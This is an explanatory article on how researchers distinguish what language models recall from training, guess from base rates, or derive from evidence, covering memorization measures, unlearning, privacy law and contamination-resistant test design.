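# Measuring what AI models can infer, as distinct from what they have memorized

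## Recalled, guessed and derived answers

A large language model may reach a correct answer by recalling it from training, guessing what is likely, or deriving it from other information. Researchers in privacy and AI safety care especially about derived answers, because they can include facts that nobody ever wrote down.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives an often-repeated example. Someone on an online forum complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn." The researchers showed the comment to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked for the writer's personal details. GPT-4 answered that the writer came from Melbourne, explaining that drivers there in particular make hook turns.

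A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand side of the road. The driver pulls forward into the junction, keeps left, waits for the lights on the cross street to turn green and then turns across all the lanes. Melbourne kept the maneuver in its center so that turning cars would not block the trams. GPT-4 had memorized some or all of this, and the prompt contained a comment complaining about a hook turn. GPT-4 combined the two to infer that the writer lives in Melbourne, a fact that was neither in the comment nor in anything GPT-4 had read.

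The model could not have recalled facts about the comment's writer, because the writer does not exist. Staab and colleagues invented all the examples they published, keeping them similar to real Reddit comments that they withheld for privacy. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) wrongly presents the comment as a real Reddit post. The example illustrates inference very clearly, but it is not evidence of how often models get such things right.

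The inference is also not certain. Cyclists are allowed to make hook turns throughout Australia, so one in Sydney could have typed the same complaint. Taiwan also requires scooter riders to make them at most intersections. Melbourne is only the most likely answer, so even this clear example of deriving an answer relies on a sense of what is common in different places.

### What goes into a model

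A model's training data is the writing that developers use to train it. King and Saade (2026) list scraped websites, licensed material, large platforms' user data and chatbot conversations among the sources in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, and note that developers are reluctant to disclose them. Testers therefore often cannot check whether the training data contained the answer to a question.

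Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model's predictions come closer to the actual text. Whatever the model knows afterward is stored in these parameters, so it is called parametric knowledge. Nobody can look up individual records in them. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model cannot recall an event from after its cutoff, although it may predict one.

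The prompt is the text or image that a user then gives the model. In a test, the evidence is the part of the prompt relevant to the question, which in the example is the comment. Many systems also have tools, such as web search.

A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Recent models do this by default, and users can often set how much they do it, a setting called reasoning effort. A chain of thought is only weak evidence that the model worked the answer out, because writing one can also help the model recall a stored fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked thirteen models simple one-step questions about facts from Wikipedia. Thinking first helped considerably, mostly with facts that the models had stored but could not produce without it.

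### Three routes to the same answer

Recall means producing an answer that is stored in the weights. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking where the band Oasis played its first show. A model that has retained this fact from its training data answers "the Boardwalk" without inferring anything.

A model without that fact might still answer correctly by reasoning that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk, a well-known Manchester club in the 1990s, put on early gigs by new bands. Calderon and colleagues offer this chain as an example of inference, but it establishes only that the Boardwalk is a likely answer. Here, a derived answer is a correct answer that the model did not store and reached by combining evidence with other facts. Calderon and colleagues put reasoning over several facts and "educated guessing" into one category. That is reasonable for their purpose,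 which was to isolate recall, but too coarse for isolating derivation.

The remaining way to answer is to guess from base rates, meaning how common each possible answer is. Changing the evidence is the practical way to tell a guess from a derivation. Someone who guesses that an English-speaking forum user lives in the United States will guess that whatever the user wrote. But GPT-4's answer, "Melbourne", depended on two words, and it would have made no sense if the commenter had complained about a delayed subway train.

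Researchers can mistake guesses for discoveries for a long time. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, re-examined a family of privacy attacks on machine-learning models simpler than language models. The attacker has most of a person's record and uses a model trained on that record to fill in a missing field, such as race or gender. They compared the attacks with a rule that ignored the model and always named the most common value. The rule beat three of the attacks in three of four settings, and it was right 78% of the time on race in census data. Most of what had looked like leakage came from knowing the population, but not all of it. When the attacker had only 50 records to learn from, about half of the top 100 picks for one ethnicity were correct in an attack that used the model's internals, compared with a quarter for statistical guessing.

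*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, suggests testing for recall by training a second model on the same data minus the record in question. If the second model cannot produce a detail from that record, the original had probably memorized it. If it can, it learned enough about the world in general to predict the detail. Few outsiders can afford to train a large model twice, so testers mostly need cheaper methods.

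Deriving an answer always uses stored knowledge. GPT-4 could place the commenter only because it had memorized where drivers make hook turns. An answer is derived if the model worked it out rather than recalled it, even if it recalled every premise. Some test questions therefore require hardly any reasoning. In the study by Staab and colleagues, some items depend on one obscure fact, such as where a local drink comes from, while others require putting several clues together, and the headline accuracy covers both.

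A single accuracy figure hides all of this, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a model recalls the answer to a share *r* of the questions, derives it for a share *d* of the rest, and guesses at whatever is left with a success rate of *g*. Its accuracy *A* is then

*A* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *g*).

If each question has two equally likely answers, *g* is one half. An accuracy of 72% then fits a model that recalls nothing and derives 44% of the answers, but it equally fits one that recalls 44% and derives none. Distinguishing the two models requires measuring *r* and *g*, not adding more test items. The formula is also crude, since the chance of guessing correctly may differ on hard questions.

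### Where the premises lie

How to do that depends on where the model gets its premises. In many tests, the tester puts the evidence in the prompt. The model might have to infer a person's age or city from their comments, name the author of an unsigned text, or identify where a photograph was taken. The model still uses its own background knowledge, but the tester can remove the evidence and measure the score that remains. This score, which comes from base rates and incidental cues, is the floor of the test.

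Other tests supply only a question, so the model has to draw all the premises from its weights. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented a network of a hundred people in which Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father and Camila Flores's husband. A model that has learned both facts can answer that Wyatt is Camila's child (the rule treats stepchildren as children). To do so, it has to connect them through Xavier, whom the question doesn't mention. Researchers call such an unstated intermediate item the bridge entity. Because the question contains no evidence, testers can't check for inference by removing it. They have to establish by other means that the model knows both facts and has never been shown the conclusion.

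Premises can also be scattered across the training data in pieces that are useless individually. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes further training GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on thousands of statements of the distance between "City 50337" and a known city, such as Sydney (16,900 km). City 50337 was Paris, but no statement named it, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from it. The researchers then asked which country City 50337 is in, with no distances in the prompt and no chain of thought, and did the same for four other hidden cities. The model consistently beat a baseline that scored the same answers against questions about the wrong cities. Drawing a conclusion from training data in this way is called out-of-context reasoning. It doesn't fit the definition of a derived answer perfectly, because the researchers think the model probably works out the city during training,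 so "Paris" may already be stored in the weights when the question is asked. The answer still counts as derived because no document supplied it.

A model with web search can find premises that were in neither its weights nor the prompt. It can also find the finished answer. Copying an answer, like recalling one, is not deriving it, so a tester needs the log of what the model looked up.

The question "what can this model infer?" therefore has no answer until someone specifies the evidence, tools and reasoning effort. A model's inferential reach is the range of questions it can answer by derivation under those conditions. Whether a test can ever put an upper limit on that reach is a harder problem.

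### What deletion and privacy law miss

Developers sometimes want a model not to know a fact, such as a private detail or a step in making a pathogen. They can filter the fact out of the training data or try to remove it from the trained model (machine unlearning). Both methods work against recall, but the model may still be able to derive the fact.

Wu and colleagues made this precise. Let *K* be the facts a model knows, *U* the facts a procedure removes, and *R* a set of rules of inference; write Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*) for everything that follows from what is left. The procedure has "deeply" unlearned a fact *k* only if

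*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*).

Deleting "Camila's child is Wyatt" fails this test as long as the two facts about Xavier remain. Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four fairly small models, trying to delete a single fact each time. The methods either left too many supporting facts in place or erased more than a fifth of the unrelated facts.

Newer models have the same problem. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested deletion on facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still hold that both are children of Arthur and Molly, which implies the deleted fact. They scored deletion from 0 (supporting facts untouched) to 1 (every known path to the fact broken). With one method on Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, deleting only the target facts scored 0.39. Deleting all the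 supporting facts as well scored 0.999, but the model then gave its old answer to only 20% of questions about neighboring facts, down from 93%. Deleting a few well-chosen supporting facts scored 0.58 and kept that figure at 84%. The problem was smaller on another model, Qwen3.5, where deleting the targets alone scored about 0.8 with four of five methods. The score measures whether the premises survive, not whether the model would actually combine them. Even so, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) also concluded that evaluations that ignore related facts often considerably overstate how much a model has forgotten.

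Filtering a dangerous fact out of training data can leave hints scattered across the remaining documents, from which a model may infer the fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, the identity of City 50337 stands in for a fact removed from every document, and the distances stand in for the remaining hints. The models succeeded inconsistently, particularly when they were smaller or the patterns were complicated, so filtering probably still helps. How much it helps depends on how well a model can infer what was removed.

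Privacy law has a related gap. Staab and colleagues point out that memorization threatens only what is in the training data, while inference can work on any text shown to the model. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) argues that such rules deal mainly with stored records and outputs, and that it remains unclear how they apply to learned patterns, which can let a model infer traits of a person or their family without a copy of that person's DNA. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that access and erasure rights do extend to information embedded in a model. If courts agree, those rights would cover facts a model has stored about someone. They would not help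 the commenter in Melbourne, because the model has stored nothing about that person and relies instead on knowing where hook turns are used, which is not personal data.

Some laws address inferences, though Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, describe their status as heavily disputed among legal scholars. According to *Privacy by proxy*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Colorado Privacy Act treats certain algorithmic conclusions as sensitive data and requires companies to delete them. A company can delete a conclusion, however, and keep the model that would draw it again. In 2025, by Stanford Law School's account, the European Court of Justice held that data without direct identifiers remain personal data if re-identification is "reasonably likely" given the means available to the recipient. A language model seems to be one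 of those means. If so, what models can derive from a text affects whether the text is personal data.

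## Checking whether the model already stores the answer

Before concluding that a model inferred an answer, a tester has to rule out that the model memorized it. How well a tester can do this depends on what the developer has released. A tester who has the training data can search it for the answer, or remove the answer and retrain the model. If only the weights are available, the tester can still compute the probability the model assigns to a given text. The developers of the strongest models release neither, so testers have to work out what those models have memorized from their answers to well-chosen questions.

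### Searching the training data

A few developers publish their training data, and the obvious check for their models is to search that data for the answer. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an engine that can search a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write, for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive tokens) of any length.

Such a search can miss documents that state the same fact in different words. A fan might have described Oasis's first show as "their debut at a Manchester club" and named the Boardwalk two paragraphs later, or written about it in Portuguese. Finding no match is therefore only weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training data. Even a match doesn't prove that the model stored the fact, because models retain only part of what they train on.

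Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much a search of the training data for particular wordings can miss. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. When they instead deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

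Near-copies seem to explain most of the 40%. The researchers checked a few cases at random and in each one found near-copies that differed slightly from the deleted passage. The passages that survived the strict filter tended to be patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. So a model can reproduce text word for word without having stored it. The risk here is mistaking inference for memory, which is the opposite of the usual risk in tests of inference.

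Liu and colleagues also deliberately hid text. They took passages of about 1,000 characters, too recent for the models to have seen, and made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, for example by swapping half the tokens for random ones. After brief further training on the corrupted versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce an original. A search for the original sentences would have found nothing. This matters for the contamination checks that developers report. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI checked GPT-4 for shared runs of 50 characters, and Meta checked Llama 3 for runs of eight tokens.

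### Training with and without the answer

The retraining test that *SoK* suggests avoids the problem of wording, because it measures what a text did to the model. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns it into a definition. Let *f* be a model trained on a random subset *S* of the data, and let *M*(*f*, *x*) be the share of tokens in a text *x* that *f* predicts correctly. Then

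mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*f*, *x*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*M*(*f*, *x*) | *x* not in *S*].

A passage of Roman numerals scores about zero, because models predict it equally well without having seen it, while a random password scores close to one if the model has learned it. Training a new pair of models for every text would be impractical, so the researchers trained one batch of models, each on a different random subset of the data. Each text is in the training data of some models but not others, so the same batch can be used to score every text.

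A cheaper method replaces the retrained models with a single reference model. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization in bits. If the tested model gives a text probability *p* and the reference model gives it *p*₀, the tested model has memorized

log₂( max(*p*, *p*₀) / *p*₀ )

bits of it. Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻²⁰. The tested model then holds 40 bits about that sentence beyond what general knowledge of language supplies. The method has a weakness for the present purpose. For real text, the reference was a model trained on much more data, including the tested model's own. Anything that both models memorized therefore counts as predictable.

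Morris and colleagues used the same measure to estimate how much a model can store. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict only what it has stored. The stored amount rose with the size of the dataset until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The limit depends on the experiment, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in models that learned random labels.

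These capacity figures can show that a model hasn't stored all its training text, but not that it hasn't stored a particular fact, such as where Oasis first played. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly like the smaller Llama 3, that is about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. This is far too little to store the text, so much of what the model does with language must rest on general patterns. But if a short fact took up 100 bits, the model would still have room for almost 300 million facts.

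The reference-model approach also suggests a shortcut called membership inference, which means guessing from a model's confidence in a text whether the text was in its training data. This works on small models with small datasets, but Morris and colleagues predict that it will do no better than chance on an average text for models trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter, as all recent models have been. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.55 to 0.60 for several versions tried on nine open models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

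### Planting facts

A tester who controls the training can also plant facts and check whether the model stores them. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with additions that made up less than 0.1% of the total. They randomly assigned each addition to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items that appeared zero times show how well a model can guess without having seen them.

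Some of the additions were biographies of invented people. One describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, on May 15, 1968, and gives her college, her email address and a long random identifier. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model most of a biography and asked for a missing detail, it was right nearly every time, even when the biography had appeared only 16 times in the smaller of two training sets. When they gave it only the name, accuracy dropped considerably. A tester who asked only where Dora Sloan went to college could conclude that the model had never learned the answer, and then mistake a later correct answer for an inference.

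Wei and colleagues found the same dependence on format in other tests. They planted chat logs and asked the model to pick a user's persona from ten descriptions, given the username, and it did little better than chance. When they asked it to pick the username from ten, given the persona, it reached 34% in the best case, with chats that had appeared 64 times. They also planted questions from WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences. Models trained on a question in one format did worse on it in another format than on questions they had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their scores as lower bounds on what the models had memorized.

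The number of times a fact appears in the training data turned out to be a poor guide to whether the model knows it. The same number of copies of a planted text left a weaker trace when the model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memory of it. Yet a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks.

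### Extracting text from the weights

A tester who doesn't have the training data can still check whether a model will recite a text. Usually, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. If it does, researchers say they have extracted the passage. It is hard to decide when a match is too close for the model to have predicted the text without memorizing it.

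*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test for memorization can give a false positive. An earlier method counts a sentence as memorized if a search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. With Llama 2, the search finds such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take. It also finds one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after Llama 2 came out. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

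They correct for this by running the same procedure on text that the model cannot have seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the cutoff of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and 5,000 similar passages from after it. Given 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the old passages and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was just predictable text. When the model had to complete the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

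For a method that gives each text a score, such as the probability of completing it, the comparison becomes a statistical test. Let *s* be the score of the text in question and *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ the scores of *n* unseen texts of the same kind. Then compute

*p* = (1 + the number of *w*ᵢ that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1).

A tester who claims memorization only when *p* is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag an unseen text as memorized at most 1% of the time. This holds only if the texts treated as unseen are comparable and were in fact unseen.

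An answer in an inference test is usually much shorter than ten tokens ("Melbourne" is one or two). If even ten-token matches include so many false alarms, a one-word answer is no evidence that the model memorized it. Extraction is more useful for checking the test material. If a model can reproduce the forum comment in a test item, it may also have been trained on the replies where the commenter named their city.

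Failing to extract a text doesn't show that the model lacks it. Cooper and colleagues scored *The Da Vinci Code* with Llama 3.1 70B, using a newer book by the same author to set the threshold for memorization. The model had memorized 68.5% of the novel by this measure, but only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can clear the threshold, yet producing it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it clears the threshold and a realistic number of attempts would produce it.

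Cooper and colleagues also reject the view that extraction is unreliable evidence of memory, which they attribute to Liu and colleagues and to Morris and colleagues. Morris and colleagues had found that, with enough training text and no duplicates, models completed passages they had trained on no more often than new ones, and concluded that generalization explained every success. Cooper and colleagues answer that both groups counted near-copies of training text as unseen. That objection is strong against the 40% figure, since a model trained on a slightly different version of a license has memorized the license in any useful sense, but it is weaker against the Roman numerals. The findings of Morris and colleagues probably don't conflict with the result for *The Da Vinci Code*, because they concern an average passage without duplicates, whereas people have copied and quoted the bestseller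 all over the web.

### Profiling what a closed model knows

With a closed model, a tester can only ask questions, and *Hubble* shows that one plain question is not enough. Asking the model how familiar it is with someone is even quicker, and researchers who test authorship do this, but it yields only a rating. Calderon and colleagues developed the most thorough method so far for individual facts. They check whether the model can produce a fact in a context like those it was trained on, and separately whether it can produce the fact when asked in ordinary ways.

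The facts came from Wikipedia, which nearly every developer trains on. An automated pipeline extracted statements linking two items, such as a band and a club, and generated questions about each statement. It discarded facts that were easy to guess or had several correct answers. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each, four of them multiple-choice.

Two of the ten questions test for encoding. Both give the model the article up to the point where the answer appears, but one has the model continue the text and the other ends in a direct question. Four more test knowledge. Two ask for the item that comes later in the article ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), once in the article's wording and once in everyday language. The other two reverse the question ("Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). Reversal matters because models that can complete "A is B" often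 fail when asked what B is.

The model answers each question eight times, and another model marks the answers right or wrong. It sets aside answers that are vague, evasive or only partly right. The grade of a question *q* is the share of right answers among the rest:

*g*(*q*) = right / (right + wrong).

A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. This rule is lenient because producing a fact even once in a helpful context suggests that the model stores it. The model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions, since someone who knows a fact should not need a particular phrasing. Calderon and colleagues run the encoding questions only with thinking switched off, so that the model has less opportunity to work the answer out. They run the knowledge questions with thinking on and with it off.

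Suppose a model gave the following answers about Oasis's first show. The counts are invented, and each cell lists right, wrong and set-aside answers.

| Question | Without thinking | Grade | With thinking | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3, 1, 4 | 0.75 | not used | |
| Article, then question | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 | not used | |
| Where was the show? (article's wording) | 7, 1, 0 | 0.88 | 8, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
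| Where was the show? (everyday wording) | 6, 2, 0 | 0.75 | 8, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Which band? (article's wording) | 2, 6, 0 | 0.25 | 6, 1, 1 | 0.86 |
| Which band? (everyday wording) | 1, 6, 1 | 0.14 | 5, 3, 0 | 0.63 |

The fact counts as encoded, because 0.75 is above one half. Without thinking, it doesn't count as known, because the model usually fails when asked for the band. With thinking, all four grades exceed one half, so it counts as known, and the verdict is "recall with thinking". A change in one response out of eight could have altered that verdict. If one of the three right continuations had been wrong, that grade would have been 0.50, the fact would have counted as not encoded, and the verdict would have been "inference without encoding". Such chance differences matter little when averaged over thousands of facts, but a tester should not rely on the profile of a single fact.

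There are five profiles in all. The shares below are for two of the strongest models in the study.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 4.0% | 1.6% |
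| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Calderon and colleagues profiled thirteen models this way, with and without thinking, using about 4.5 million responses. GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%.) Obscure facts made up much of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, almost as many as from the most-visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63% of the facts it encoded from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited.

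A test of inference could therefore count stored facts as inferred ones. Suppose a tester asks GPT-5 each question with thinking switched off, discards the questions it answers correctly, and assumes that the model does not store the answers to the rest. By the figures above, under the strict rule for knowledge, GPT-5 would encode 88% of those remaining facts. If the tester then switched thinking on and counted the new correct answers as derived, 96% of them would be facts that the model had already encoded. Wikipedia facts are an extreme case because developers train on Wikipedia so heavily, but many tests of multi-step reasoning also draw on Wikipedia.

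Inference without encoding is the profile that matters most for measuring derivation, but it is also the least reliable. It mixes derivation with guessing, and it includes facts that the model stores but that neither encoding question brought out. For Gemini 3 Pro, only 0.3% of the facts, about six, fit this profile. Another 0.2% were facts that the model knew without thinking but apparently didn't encode. Calderon and colleagues dismiss such cases as noise or grading errors, and some of the six may be noise too. They chose facts that take one step to state and are hard to guess, which leaves little to derive, so the small share doesn't mean that these models are bad at deriving answers.

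The encoding test can also err in the other direction, by counting a fact as stored when the model inferred it. The article text before the answer runs to about 100 words, and a capable model might sometimes infer the answer from it. Cooper and colleagues' remedy would work here too. Running the same kind of prompt on facts from after the model's cutoff would show how often the model can infer the answer from the text alone.

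### Why thinking helps with one-step facts

For the seven models trained to think before answering, the profile shares imply that thinking recovered 42–64% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and only 4–19% of the facts they did not encode. The paper's text rounds these ranges to 40–65% and 5–20%, but one caption gives 5–15% for non-encoded facts, and that upper limit is too low for GPT-5-mini.

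This contrast suggests that thinking mostly helps recall, but does not quite prove it. A model that lacks one fact about an obscure band probably lacks the related facts too, so it would have less to reason from. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this, but prefer recall as the explanation mainly because the questions need only one step.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined the mechanism more directly. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. They allowed up to 100 attempts per question and counted how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this figure for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. In the set labelled by difficulty, questions that needed several steps or reasoning gained no more than simple ones. The comparison is rough because there were few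 such questions, but one would expect them to gain more if thinking helped mainly by breaking problems down.

Part of the benefit of thinking came from extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thoughts with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, but repeating it past about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy. A model can evidently use the extra computation from processing empty text to find a fact, and a reader couldn't tell from the text how it did so.

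The rest came from the content of the thoughts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off. This restored most of the gain, while meaningless text of similar length helped much less. They call the effect factual priming, by analogy with how thinking of one thing makes related things easier for people to recall. Priming can also mislead the model. On one question set, thoughts with only correct facts led to a right answer 71% of the time, against 32% when at least one fact was false. Harder questions account for part of that difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared thoughts about the same question.

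An example from Gekhman and colleagues shows that recall and derivation can be hard to distinguish. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given only the first nine kings. Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as priming. But a model that had stored the order of succession, but not the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, would also have to list the kings and count. Its answer would be derived, by the definition used here. Because the list looks the same in both cases, only a separate check of whether the model encodes "Birendra was the tenth king" could show whether the answer was recalled or derived.

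An improvement from thinking therefore does not by itself show that a model derived anything. Letting a model think brings out more of its ability, but testers also need to show that the model improves on questions whose answers it does not store. The encoding test gives some evidence of that. Questions about private or very recent facts can give better evidence, since the model cannot have stored the answers.

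## Building test items that can be neither recalled nor guessed

A tester who can't find out what a model has memorized can instead write questions whose answers it could not have memorized. The tester can use private, new or invented evidence, unfamiliar rules, or a model trained only on old text. Each approach has drawbacks, and none stops a model from guessing well, so the tester also has to measure how often the model would be right without the evidence.

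### Private and newly published data

The most direct approach is to use text that nobody has published. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, for instance, tested authorship identification partly on unpublished peer reviews. A model cannot recall who wrote a text it has never seen. But private data are hard to get and need permission to use, and outsiders usually can't check the result because they can't see the data. Sending the text to a company's model also puts it on the company's servers, so testers who want to reuse it should find out whether the company trains on such requests. Even when a text is private, a model can recall the answer if it was published elsewhere, as when a newspaper has named the patient described in an unpublished medical letter.

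A model can't have memorized text published after its release, so testers can use that text without keeping it secret. This works only until newer models train on the text. Articles from December 2026 will be useless for testing most models trained in 2027, and testers have only a month of material for a model released last month. New items may also lack verified answers. Desai and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish human writing from AI writing, partly on 1,000 news articles that appeared after the release of every model in the test. Nobody could verify who or what had written the articles, so the researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of Pangram, a commercial detector. The models agreed with Pangram 93–98% of the time, but this doesn't measure their accuracy, because Pangram can be wrong.

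New items also let a tester compare a model's scores on material from before and after its release. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests whether a language model can pick out the main results of mathematics papers. It repeats the test on papers posted from November 2025 to August 2026, after the model's release, because a model that relied on remembering papers would do worse on these.

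A small difference between scores on old and new items doesn't prove that memory didn't help with the old ones. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% on periods it might have read about and 72.8% on later ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to +8.5 points. The periods also differed in how many papers they contained, and perhaps in difficulty, so even a narrow interval could not have ruled out a large effect of memory. Relying on the new items alone is safer.

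### Why the release date is safer than the stated cutoff

An event is certain to be absent from a model's training data only if it happened after the model's release. Developers often state an earlier knowledge cutoff, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) shows how uncertain these dates are. The benchmark estimates cutoffs from models' knowledge of dated events. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it found breaks at February 2023 and December 2024, while the developer gave January 2025 and the model's own answer was April 2024. Anthropic released the model in May 2025, so an event from March 2025 falls after all four dates but could still have been in the training data.

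Information from after the cutoff can get into a model because developers continue to train it after collecting most of its text. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026), a report on a system that generates research hypotheses, therefore uses the release date. Estimating the cutoff from the model's behavior is too inaccurate to replace it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that a method based on how well models predict dated text was off by an average of 2.7 years across 13 models. A newer method based on verb tenses was still off by about nine months.

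A stated cutoff can also be later than the actual end of the training data on a subject. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched OLMo 2's training data for documents from the US central bank's rate-setting committee and dated the last of them to November 2, 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. This error can't cause a tester to mistake a recalled answer for an inferred one, but it spoils a comparison of results from before and after the cutoff, because the tester counts a year of unseen documents as seen.

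The release date has to be for the exact model version. *LLMLagBench* lists DeepSeek-V3-0324 under December 2024, when the original DeepSeek-V3 came out, but this version came out in March 2025. Test items also need careful dating, because a journal article may have been online as a preprint for a year, and a forecasting question may concern something already under way. *WorldReasoner* (2026) therefore drops a question for any model whose training cutoff falls after the question's estimated start, even if the outcome came after the cutoff. Without this filter, models with recent cutoffs looked considerably better at forecasting.

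Any model that helps with grading needs the same check. In *ShadowMiner v1*, a panel of three models labeled each hypothesis as new or existing, and those labeled "existing" turned up more often in later papers. That result would be expected if a judge had been trained on those papers, and one of the three was recent enough to have been. When an older model, OpenAI's o3, did the labeling, the difference was no longer statistically significant. If the tested model can search the web, an early release date doesn't prevent it from finding the answers.

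### Invented entities

A tester who makes up the facts doesn't have to worry about dates, because no model can have stored where an invented person lives. But an invented item may be easier or harder than a real one for reasons that have nothing to do with recall, so Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, paired invented items with real ones. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten versions of every article with different names, numbers and dates, and searched the web to make sure the new names didn't exist. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article mentioned fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

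This took about 200 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, but human annotators had to correct almost half of the questions and answers.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The reported drop of up to 15.7 points comes from one small model on one type of question. Over all such reasoning questions, that model lost 7.8 points.

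It isn't clear how much of the drop is due to recall. When models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so they were not simply reciting it. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, lost 7.0 points on the reasoning questions, but it lost just as much on questions whose answers the document stated outright. Memory may have been helping with the real documents, or unfamiliar names may make any document harder to read. If unfamiliar names are the cause, tests with invented entities understate what models can derive about real ones.

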